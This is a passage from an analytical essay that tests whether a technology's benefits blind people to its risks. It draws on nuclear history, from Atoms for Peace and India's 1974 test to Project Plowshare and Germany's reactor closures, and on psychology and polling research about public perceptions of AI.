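He proposes an early détente between the superpowers, including an agreement to keep models like Mythos from spreading. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable. The precedent suggests the opposite, since the Soviet Union was in that same position when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

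An offer that required the leader to give something up might have been harder to dismiss. In 1944 Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and making the Soviets partners. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill refused to make any concession to Moscow. Ord doubts that anyone can say whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War, but notes that it would have given away very little, because Soviet spies were already inside Los Alamos. If an American lead in AI lasts only 6 to 18 months, sharing part of it with China might also give away less than it seems to, although a government that handed over an attack tool like Mythos would be exposed to attack for all of those months.

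## The promised benefits of nuclear technology and what they hid

When President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the weapon offered ordinary citizens nothing except, perhaps, protection. Less than four years later, his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, promised the world electricity and medicine from the same science. If benefits can hide a technology's risks, we should see it in how governments used those promises.

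### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower began his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the United Nations on December 8, with the danger. He said that the American stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. The Soviet Union also knew how to build nuclear weapons, he said, and other countries would eventually learn, "possibly all others". He then proposed that governments with nuclear programs give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity.

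The speech made the risk of nuclear war obvious, but the risk in the plan itself was much easier to miss. Eisenhower called it a great virtue that work could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. Seven years earlier, in 1946, the U.S. government report behind the Baruch Plan had taken the opposite view. It described the peaceful and military development of atomic energy as largely interchangeable, and concluded that no country could be trusted to develop atomic power on its own.

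Historians and participants disagree about Eisenhower's motives. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, told WGBH that the proposal was not primarily propaganda and that Eisenhower wanted to start negotiating with Moscow, however modestly. Sokolski (2024), in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, says peaceful nuclear power was a political gambit from the start. Some of the record supports Sokolski. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. During Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

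The Soviet Union replied with an early version of the argument that a technology's benefits can hide its risks. In April 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed Dulles a memorandum, which the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* summarizes. Molotov pointed out that reactors producing electricity on an industrial scale also produce material for weapons. He added that the plan might look like disarmament and lead the world to ignore the more pressing problem of banning the use of nuclear weapons. Dulles answered that the plan was never meant to control weapons, and that ways could be devised to stop anyone diverting material from power reactors.

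Molotov had his own reasons for saying this, since a ban on using nuclear weapons would have removed what Dulles called the free nations' strongest defense. In later talks, Soviet diplomats supported India and other countries that opposed safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to catch diversion to weapons. But Molotov was right about the reactors, and American experts agreed. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, told a State Department official that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it had plutonium.

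A month later Harold Knapp, an analyst at the Atomic Energy Commission, assessed the danger, and Farley (1955) recorded his conclusions for the State Department in *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy*. Knapp thought the main threat came from the spread of reactors and of the skill to separate plutonium, and much less from the material that the United States would give away. He estimated that any fairly advanced industrial country could learn from published work how to build a separation plant for about half a million dollars. A reactor would cost it another $10 to $15 million and produce 20 to 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

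American officials went ahead anyway. Within a year of the speech they had begun training foreign scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, declassified hundreds of studies and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. They wrote rules against military use but enforced them loosely.

The Arms Control Association's history attributes this partly to officials being so taken up with the scientific, commercial and political gains from exports that they paid too little attention to what the recipients might want for their own security. Many also felt a duty to put such a great discovery to use, whatever the risks. This is close to what Tristan Harris describes, although some of the benefits they saw were advantages over the Soviet Union, which they feared would win over poorer countries by offering them reactors first.

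Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of course materials, traces American planners' neglect of small diversions of nuclear material to their fear of a surprise attack big enough to knock the United States out. They tried to prevent diversions of hundreds of bombs' worth of material and hardly considered a country that diverted enough for two or three bombs a threat. If this explanation is right, officials discounted the risk because of a mistaken theory of war, not because of the technology's benefits, and they might have made the same mistake about a technology with no civilian use.

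Time instead argues that Atoms for Peace obscured the harm done by uranium mining. Between 1944 and 1986, mining companies working for the government took some 30 million tons of ore from Navajo land, and the work did lasting damage to miners' health. The promise of peaceful power did not cause the mining, which began nine years before the Atoms for Peace speech and supplied much of its uranium for weapons. But the promise may have made it easier for people elsewhere not to ask where the uranium came from.

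### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous promise of the period in September 1954. He told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter", know famine only from history, travel with little danger and live far longer.

Defenders of nuclear power have said that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the Atomic Energy Commission was then studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, a government historian, found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers when he researched the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The speech dealt with fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, on which all commercial reactors rely. Days later, when radio interviewers asked Strauss about power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said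 he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion program in 1955, he called fusion power a "very long range" prospect.

Strauss told the audience he was speaking for himself, and few people in the power industry believed him. The head of a Cleveland power company called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and the trade journal *Electrical World* called it a delusion. The government expected that reactors would not compete on price for at least a decade. The Atlantic Council (2018) notes that much of the rest of his forecast came true, such as longer lives and faster travel, though cheap atomic power had little to do with it.

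The phrase is therefore weak evidence that a promise kept people from seeing the risks. It was also about price, so it is little guide to what anyone thought of accidents, and the people with money at stake took accidents seriously. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Private insurers would not cover nearly that much, and power companies would not build without insurance. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what a company could owe after an accident and committed the government to cover most of that amount.

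Congress knew about the risk in this case but wanted the benefit, so it moved much of the risk from the companies to the public. This resembles Amodei's "glittering prize" more than Harris's account of attention. The same could happen with AI if governments limited developers' liability to keep them building.

### India's test

India shows what a peaceful nuclear program could lead to. In the mid-1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* puts the reactor's cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid. The United States provided the heavy water, a form of water that slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. As such a reactor runs, some of its uranium turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate from the spent fuel.

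American officials were keen to please India because they feared it would move closer to Moscow and Beijing. They promised the heavy water four years before the reactor was ready. An American exhibition at the New Delhi trade fair in late 1955 featured a thirty-foot-high reactor diagram and drew nearly two million visitors. Between 1954 and 1974, Washington gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants, mostly for a power station at Tarapur.

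Signs of trouble appeared early. In January 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, asked whether the Americans would share technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions. In May he turned down a standard research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards. He more or less called the safeguards an insult to India's peaceful intentions. The Americans refused both requests, but according to the Arms Control Association's history, they never suspected him of wanting a bomb. Rabi's warning about India came that September. Officials seem to have understood the general danger without connecting it to Bhabha.

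CIRUS started up in July 1960. The agreement with Canada included only minimal safeguards, and in 1968 Canadian officials were "unsettled" to find that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive. Firstpost reports an estimate that India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about two Nagasaki-type bombs.

The dispute was then over what "peaceful" meant. India had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and its officials insisted that this allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. In late 1970 the State Department told them that it did not, because nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test. But the United States was itself setting off what it called peaceful nuclear explosions at the time, and continued until 1973. Schneider cited the 1970 warning after India's test, in the State Department cable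 *Indian Nuclear Explosion*.

India tested its nuclear device on May 18, 1974, surprising Washington. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that there had been warnings. In January 1972 State Department analysts wrote that India could probably hide its preparations, because American intelligence gave the subject only modest priority. That August an official estimate put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". A review after the test found that the same evidence had justified odds of 60 to 40 in favor, and that reporting on the subject had fallen off in the twenty months before the test.

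By the early 1970s, nobody in Washington was still excited about atomic energy for India. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger were occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, and cared little about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promised benefits help explain why India got a reactor with weak safeguards in the 1950s, but not why nobody acted on the warnings of those later years.

In *Atoms for Peace*, Weiss (2003) considers it settled that the program of that name spread the bomb. Foreign Policy (1986) described India as the first and only country to explode a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use. Nuclear Engineering International, however, notes that only France, China and Israel acquired nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1974, and that international inspections began in the same period. The Arms Control Association's history agrees with Weiss about India, Pakistan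 and Israel, but adds that rules that grew out of the program helped to detect and stop military use in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the program. Knapp believed in 1955 that an industrial country could build what it needed from published work, which suggests that secrecy would only have delayed such a country. But the program had helped to publish that work, and India in 1955 was not an advanced industrial country. Without cheap reactors and training, India would probably have taken longer.

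### Digging with nuclear explosions

Edward Teller's laboratory at Livermore, California, began Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. The next year Teller proposed using them to blast harbors in Alaska, a canal across the Alaskan peninsula and a channel through a reef in the Marshall Islands, and to extract oil from shale. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) presents the project as part of Eisenhower's effort to turn the atom from a tool of destruction into a benefit.

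The showpiece was the Sedan test on July 6, 1962. Engineers detonated a 104-kiloton device 635 feet under the Nevada desert. The blast threw out some 12 million tons of soil and left a crater 1,280 feet wide and 320 feet deep. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Plowshare Program* reported that work at the crater in 1963 had "conclusively proved" that nuclear explosives could safely move earth on a large scale. As evidence, it cited radiation on the crater floor, which was low enough for people to work there seven months after the blast. That evidence left out the dust cloud from the explosion, which rose 12,000 feet and dropped fallout on several states, according to HistoryNet.

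Officials who wanted the program to succeed had measured the risk where it was most likely to look acceptable. The commission also paid for biological studies at Cape Thompson in Alaska, where Project Chariot was to blast a harbor with five explosions. Biologists there looked at the food chain instead and saw that lichen collects fallout, caribou eat lichen, and the local Inupiat ate caribou. The Inupiat opposed the plan, and the commission eventually dropped it.

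The Soviet program began later and grew much larger.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 35, in 27 tests | About 120 |
| Years | 1961–1973 | 1965–1988 |
| Best-known crater | Sedan, 104 kilotons | Chagan, 140 kilotons |
| Main uses tried | Excavation, gas production | Seismic surveys, oil and gas production, underground storage, putting out gas-well fires |

In January 1965, the Chagan nuclear explosion dammed a river in Kazakhstan and created a lake that is still radioactive. Its fallout reached Japan, and the United States asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the 1963 treaty, which prohibits explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. After a few more trials, Soviet engineers mostly stopped using nuclear explosions for excavation and kept to deep explosions. Some of these worked, including a 30-kiloton explosion in 1966 that shut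 off a gas well in Uzbekistan that had burned for nearly three years. Others leaked radioactive material, and people living nearby had no say and often no warning. The explosions ended in 1988, as Mikhail Gorbachev sought an end to nuclear testing and Soviet citizens began to protest openly after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

The American program ended sooner because no one could show that it was worth the money. Three tests under gas fields in New Mexico and Colorado released gas, and the first raised production six- to eightfold, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*. But the Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* records that the government and its partners had spent about $82 million on the tests by 1974 and could expect to recover only $12 to $33 million over 25 years. Companies were also learning to fracture rock with high-pressure water instead.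 Western states worried that the gas would contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and neither Congress nor the public showed much enthusiasm.

Plowshare's managers knew from the start that a device for digging harbors was much the same as a bomb, which is why the Atomic Energy Commission at first kept the program secret. The promise of benefits still had some political force. In June 1957 Teller and two colleagues told Eisenhower, who was considering a test ban, that more testing would produce "clean" explosives with peaceful as well as military uses. Nearly forty years later, in the talks on a complete test ban, China held out for an exception for peaceful explosions.

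Governments chose restraint both times. Eisenhower stopped testing in 1958, which also halted Plowshare before its first explosion, and China gave up its demand for a peaceful-explosion exemption in 1996. Teller may also have wanted to keep testing weapons even if no harbors were ever dug, in which case the benefits were a pretext. Either way, nuclear excavation had no customers who would miss it, so a government that restricted an AI product with a hundred million users would meet resistance that no test ban faced.

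### When fear hides the benefits

Nuclear power is the best case for the opposite claim, that fear can hide a technology's benefits. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that it had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. To estimate the deaths prevented, they assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have produced the reactors' electricity, and multiplied that electricity by the deaths that air pollution from each fuel causes per unit.

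The estimate depends heavily on the choice of coal as the alternative. At the death rates it uses, natural gas kills about a tenth as many people as coal for the same electricity, so if gas had replaced the reactors, the figure would be under 200,000. Even 200,000 is about forty times the estimated number of deaths from nuclear power. Benjamin Sovacool and several other energy researchers objected that the right comparison was with renewable energy and efficiency. That is a fair objection to building reactors today, but it is weaker for the 1970s and 1980s, when wind and solar power were too expensive to replace a national fleet of reactors.

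Studies of plant closures have better evidence, because researchers can see what replaced the reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity within months. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) used hourly data on German power plants to model how they would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imports filled most of the gap, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this came from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimates of cost and deaths both depend on how accurately the model describes a Germany that kept its reactors, and the cost also depends on the value the researchers put on a life. But even the highest estimates they found for the avoided costs of accidents and waste were far below $12 billion.

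Japan also shut its reactors after the accident, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that this led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014, more than the accident itself caused.

Both fear and cost held back nuclear power. Reactors in the United States and elsewhere ran far over budget, and once governments opened electricity markets to competition, few investors would wait a decade or more for a return. Some of the cost came from safety rules that followed public alarm, so the effects of cost and fear are hard to separate. In Germany, though, the reactors were already built and running, which makes fear the more likely reason for closing them early.

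The benefit that Germans gave up was easy to miss, because people who are spared a death from air pollution never find out that a reactor saved them. The danger was easy to see, since people watched the explosions at Fukushima on television. With AI, people see the benefits every day, while the gravest danger is still a forecast. Someone who judges by what is easy to picture could therefore fear reactors too much and AI too little, and the benefits themselves would not be the cause of either mistake.

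Opponents of slowing AI draw a different lesson. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls the suppression of nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and says that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* grants that a superintelligence might destroy everyone but still argues for building it, saying that giving up could quickly lead to more than a billion deaths from diseases it would have cured.

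That number is hard to believe. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a billion deaths is about sixteen years of deaths worldwide. To save that many people quickly, AI would soon have to prevent most deaths. Quillette's examples are also systems that already exist, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its answer is that nobody can ban progress toward superintelligence without stunting AI medicine too. This is the main point of dispute, because if governments can restrict the largest general models and leave medical tools alone, most of the billion lives no longer count as a loss from the restrictions.

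The nuclear precedent does support the narrower argument that caution harms people who are easy to overlook, and that anyone proposing a pause in AI should estimate how many it would harm. But other countries can learn from a reactor accident, even one as bad as Chernobyl, and change course. Societies could have built reactors a few at a time, watched the results and built more. The same approach suits most uses of AI. It fails for a system that nobody can switch off, because the first bad result might leave no chance to change course. Estimates of the deaths nuclear power avoided don't help us assess that risk.

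### Whether the weapons kept the peace

Quillette also disputes the bright-side argument's assumption that nuclear weapons, at least, had no bright side. It credits mutual assured destruction with much of the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's term for the period since 1945 in which great powers have not fought a world war, and with part of the growth in wealth and population over that time. On this view, abolishing nuclear weapons would be catastrophic because it would make another world war possible.

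The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the peace between the superpowers. He thought the memory of the Second World War and the certainty that another would be ruinous were enough to deter both sides, neither of which had much to gain from a war. Europe's great powers had also avoided war with one another from 1871 to 1914, without nuclear weapons, and the war that followed was worse than any they had known.

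The peace since 1945 may also be nothing unusual. Aaron Clauset (2018) analyzed wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that this peace was not long enough to stand out from the ordinary variation in the record. It would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could be confident that the underlying risk of large wars had changed. Deterrence may still have worked, but the length of the peace cannot yet prove it.

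The same problem affects estimates of the danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% in every year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the world would have had about a 93% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 1% a year, the chance would still have been about 46%. Avoiding nuclear war for this long is only twice as likely at the lower rate, so it is rather weak evidence about which rate is right. Near misses are better evidence, such as when Soviet satellites falsely reported an American attack in 1983 and when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile in 1995.

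Quillette mentions both false alarms and still concludes that the weapons are worth keeping. It estimates that a third world war would kill more than 90 million people without nuclear weapons and billions with them. If "billions" means two billion, and if a world war between nuclear powers would turn nuclear, the weapons save lives on average only if they cut the chance of such a war by a factor of more than 22. They may have reduced it that much, but nobody knows whether they have.

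The bright-side argument depends less on whether deterrence works than on many governments believing that it does. Quillette concedes that the long peace has led many people to forget the underlying risk. Each year of peace strengthens confidence in deterrence, whether or not the danger has fallen.

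## Experiments and surveys on whether benefits hide risks

The promise of atomic power seems to have made American officials careless about reactor exports, and fear of reactors seems to have made Germans overlook the benefits of their own. Psychologists have produced both effects in experiments and explain them by the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by affect, the feeling that it is good or bad. If this habit extends to AI, someone who likes a chatbot will think AI is safer without having learned anything about its safety.

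### Liking a technology and fearing it

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people who judged an activity or technology to be high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. This pattern was linked to their overall opinion of the activity or technology. Actual risk and benefit should be largely unrelated, or even rise together, since people rarely accept a dangerous activity unless they benefit from it.

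People asked about a technology's risk may subtract its benefits and report what is left, which would lower their risk ratings for beneficial technologies even if feelings played no part. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to test whether feelings were the cause instead. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for their risk and their benefit to society. About half of the students had only five seconds for each rating, with a clock counting down on the screen. The researchers assumed that people in a hurry can't weigh pros and cons and have to go by feeling.

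The researchers then correlated the students' risk ratings with their benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 means one rating falls at a constant rate as the other rises, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across items, the correlation averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power plants the figures were −0.30 and −0.07, but the groups were too small to distinguish either figure from zero.

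The second experiment is closer to the claim about AI. A little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Some students read that the benefits were high, and others read that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average risk rating for it from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text was not about benefits.

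Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the average shifts in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75, but averaging made the effect look more dependable than it was. The text changed an individual student's targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%. For nuclear power, both ratings changed as intended less than one time in five.

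### The same experiment with 1,552 people

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. The table gives the average change in the rating of whichever each text did not discuss, risk or benefit.

| What participants read | Rating that the text left out | Average change (10-point scale) |
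|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

The drop of 0.62 points in risk ratings illustrates the bright-side argument, since people who read that a technology was useful then thought it less dangerous. The effect is real but modest. It may also be smaller than 0.62, because no group rated the technologies twice without reading a text in between, and even people who read that the benefits were low gave slightly lower risk ratings the second time. Texts praising the benefits and texts belittling them differed in effect by only 0.48 points.

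Playing down the benefits of a technology did not make it seem riskier. This is a problem for the argument that benefits hide risks, because if they did, people should see more risk when the benefits seem smaller. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may correctly sense that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. Whatever the reason, critics who persuade the public that AI is overrated shouldn't expect this to alert people to its dangers.

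Alarming texts lowered perceived benefits more than encouraging texts lowered perceived risk. This result gives some support to the view that fear hides benefits at least as often as benefits hide risks, and the closing of Germany's reactors fits that view well. But the alarming texts were more gripping. The one about nuclear power mentioned Chernobyl and plutonium, while the encouraging one focused on oil imports and economic growth.

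Efendic and colleagues also warn that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the link between the two ratings. People might infer one rating from the other, or rely on whatever examples come to mind most easily. The evidence on mood is mixed. The link was stronger among participants who said they felt good at the time, whereas an earlier study by Västfjäll and others had found that bad moods strengthened it.

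*The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people rate riskier activities as less beneficial simply to make their answers look consistent. In the study, 575 Swedes aged 19 to 35 rated 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings across activities was −0.85 when the same people rated both, and −0.86 when one group rated the risks and another the benefits, so a wish for consistency can't explain it. Neither figure proves that people are mistaken, because taking ecstasy probably is both riskier and less useful than reading a book, another activity on the list. The better evidence of bias is that reading about either risk or benefit changes people's ratings of the other.

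Efendic and colleagues also gave 192 British participants texts about both risks and benefits. They left this group out of the analysis because it could not test the inverse link. That is a pity, because anyone who follows AI news is in much the same position.

### Dread and the unknown

Paul Slovic, who worked on the early studies of the affect heuristic, found that people's reactions to a danger also depend on two of its qualities, which *Mapping acceptance* (2024) calls dread risk and unknown risk. A risk ranks high on dread if it is catastrophic and deadly and people recoil from it. It ranks high on unknown risk if neither the public nor scientists understand it. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) confirmed this division with newer data, but for half of the risks it examined, involuntary exposure and lack of control formed a third quality.

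People dread nuclear war about as much as any risk, but they know roughly what it would do. Nuclear power inspires some of the same dread, and it also seems less well understood because radiation is invisible. AI has no single rating for dread or for how well people understand it. A chatbot that explains a washing machine inspires no dread, while a superintelligence that nobody could stop would rank among the most dreaded and least understood risks. A survey question about "AI" mixes the two. The third quality, whether people take on the risk by choice, also varies within AI, because people choose to use a chatbot but have no say in what developers train next.

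This suggests another reason why AI's gravest dangers might get too little attention. If the word "AI" brings a harmless product to mind, people will feel little dread, and the product's usefulness will hardly matter. A friendly toy would have the same effect. Tristan Harris's remark about the blinking cursor can be read this way too, since people may be reassured more by how harmless the cursor looks than by how much it helps them.

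### How people rate AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, selected to resemble the adult population, about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating was 35 for risk and −5 for usefulness.

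AI's benefits do not seem to hide its risks from these people. However, the averages depend on the choice of statements, and several were grim, such as AI deciding about our death. People rated AI most useful for medical diagnosis, at 32, and most risky in the hands of criminals, at 68. Even the highest usefulness score was below the average risk score.

The ratings show the inverse pattern. Statements that people rated as riskier also got lower ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.52), and people who saw more risk in AI overall saw less benefit (−0.64). The second figure is probably inflated because each person rated a random selection of statements. Someone who happened to draw statements about crime and warfare would report high risk and low benefit regardless of their view of AI in general.

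Across the statements, people's risk ratings had no clear relation to how likely they thought each development was. They seem to have been rating the loss *L* more than the probability *p* from the earlier illustration. Usefulness counted about twice as much as risk in their overall verdicts on AI, which might mean that they see the danger but judge AI mainly by its benefits. But rating AI "useful" is nearly the same as rating it "positive", so the comparison is biased toward benefits.

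If the experience of AI's benefits dulls people's sense of danger, users should see less risk than people who avoid it. The evidence is mixed:

- In the German survey, people who felt more at ease with AI saw somewhat more benefit (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less risk (−0.18).
- *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, found that people who had used chatbots saw more benefit in them than people who had only heard of them. It linked higher perceived risk to other traits, namely more education, left-wing politics and a habit of questioning hospital specialists closely.
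- A 2024 study by Lee and others, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier.

Surveys like these can't separate cause from effect. People who find AI frightening may avoid it, so users would look complacent even if using AI had changed no one's mind.

### Experiments with messages about AI

The cleanest test of the argument on AI would repeat Finucane's experiment, telling a random half of the participants about new medicines and then asking everyone about loss of control. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came fairly close. They took a representative sample of 2,142 Americans and showed them messages that presented AI's effect on the environment as good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation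 and more willing to subsidize the use of AI.

A message about AI's benefits can therefore weaken support for restraint, as the bright-side argument predicts. This does not show that the benefits hid a risk, because the message was about the environment, and people who learn that AI is good for the environment have one less reason to regulate it. A benefit would hide a risk if news about cleaner energy made people worry less about an unrelated danger, such as engineered viruses.

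Interest in one side of AI might also leave people with less attention for the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related worry, that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI does now. According to the University of Zurich, they found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to present threats. Their study concerned two kinds of risk rather than risks and benefits, but it counts against Harris's view that people can't hold two sides of AI in mind at once.

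*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people to find ways to mobilize the public. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and warnings about the risk to human existence ranked last in every demographic group. The danger that most resembles nuclear war is thus the hardest to rouse people about, at least in a short message, whereas parents can picture harm to children without help.

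In an older experiment, a survey published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different messages about competition with China. They then asked whether people agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most of the messages made little difference, but a warning about the risks of a race cut agreement with military investment by 27%. People who read that warning were also more likely to see the two policies as incompatible, while others tended to agree with both to a similar degree.

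The result gives some support to the idea that warnings help. But it dates from before ChatGPT, when few Americans had firm views on AI, and the researchers asked for opinions straight after the message. An appeal to national pride might also have more effect now than it did then, when the competition was less familiar.

### *The Day After*

In the conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris gave a historical example of how powerful a vivid warning can be. He said President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and was depressed for several weeks. After Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik to discuss disarmament, Harris said, the White House wrote to the film's director that the film had helped make the meeting possible. Harris hopes a new documentary, *The AI Doc*, can do something similar for AI.

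This story is about one viewer, the president. Nearly three years passed between the broadcast in November 1983 and the meeting in October 1986, and in that time the Soviet Union got a new leader who wanted a deal. The president's low spirits and a gracious note also don't show that the film changed the public's mind. To show that, researchers would have to question people before and after the film and compare them with people who had watched something else.

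The idea is still plausible. In a 2006 experiment by Keller and others, described by Efendic and colleagues, people who had looked at photographs of houses in flooded regions rated risk higher. Such an effect may not last, though. Summify's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a summary of the same conversation, says Tristan and Sam Harris discussed a "rubber band effect", in which people take in alarming news for a while and then snap back to normal.

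Harris's account of the film is also a problem for the argument that AI's benefits hide its risks. He says people avoided facing nuclear war until such films made them. Nuclear war offered them no benefits, so something else must have made them look away, and the same thing may make people look away from AI's dangers.

### AI and nuclear war in the same survey

Few surveys ask about both dangers. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that AI worried people in Britain much less than nuclear weapons or the climate did. Forecasters have ranked the dangers differently. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100. In the tournament a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.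 These were the median answers:

| Disaster by 2100 | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, according to specialists in each field | 3% | 0.55% |
| Extinction, according to superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe, according to specialists in each field | 12% | 8% |
| Catastrophe, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% |

Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Only the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. If the extinction forecasts are roughly right, the British public ranks the two extinction risks in the wrong order, as we would expect if something were hiding AI's risk. But people may reasonably worry more about weapons that exist than about an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

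The forecasters with the closer connection to AI were more worried about it. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and months of argument, with rewards for being persuasive, hardly narrowed the gap. Participants had the time and a reason to consider the risk carefully, so it is hard to explain their disagreement by saying that some of them overlooked the danger.

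### American opinion in 2026

Polls suggest that AI's benefits do not hide its risks from most Americans. In an NBC News poll that Harris cited in April 2026, 57% of Americans said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and only 27% had positive feelings about it, according to Summify. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports similar views among 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. Seventy percent expected AI to change their lives within five years, and of those, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% for the better.

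Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI as it has spread. The firm Public First has asked them each year whether AI will make society better or worse. "Better" led by 39% to 34% in 2024 and by 40% to 36% in 2025, and the answers in 2026 were more pessimistic, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). During those years AI became far more useful to far more people. If daily benefits strongly lowered people's sense of risk, opinion should have improved, unless something else outweighed that effect. News of layoffs and fake videos may have done so.

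One reply from defenders of the argument is that the poll measures how concerned people are, not how concerned they would be if AI did nothing for them. Perhaps 80% of Americans would then think the risks greater. But the experiment by Efendic and colleagues gives no reason to expect this, because people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to think it riskier.

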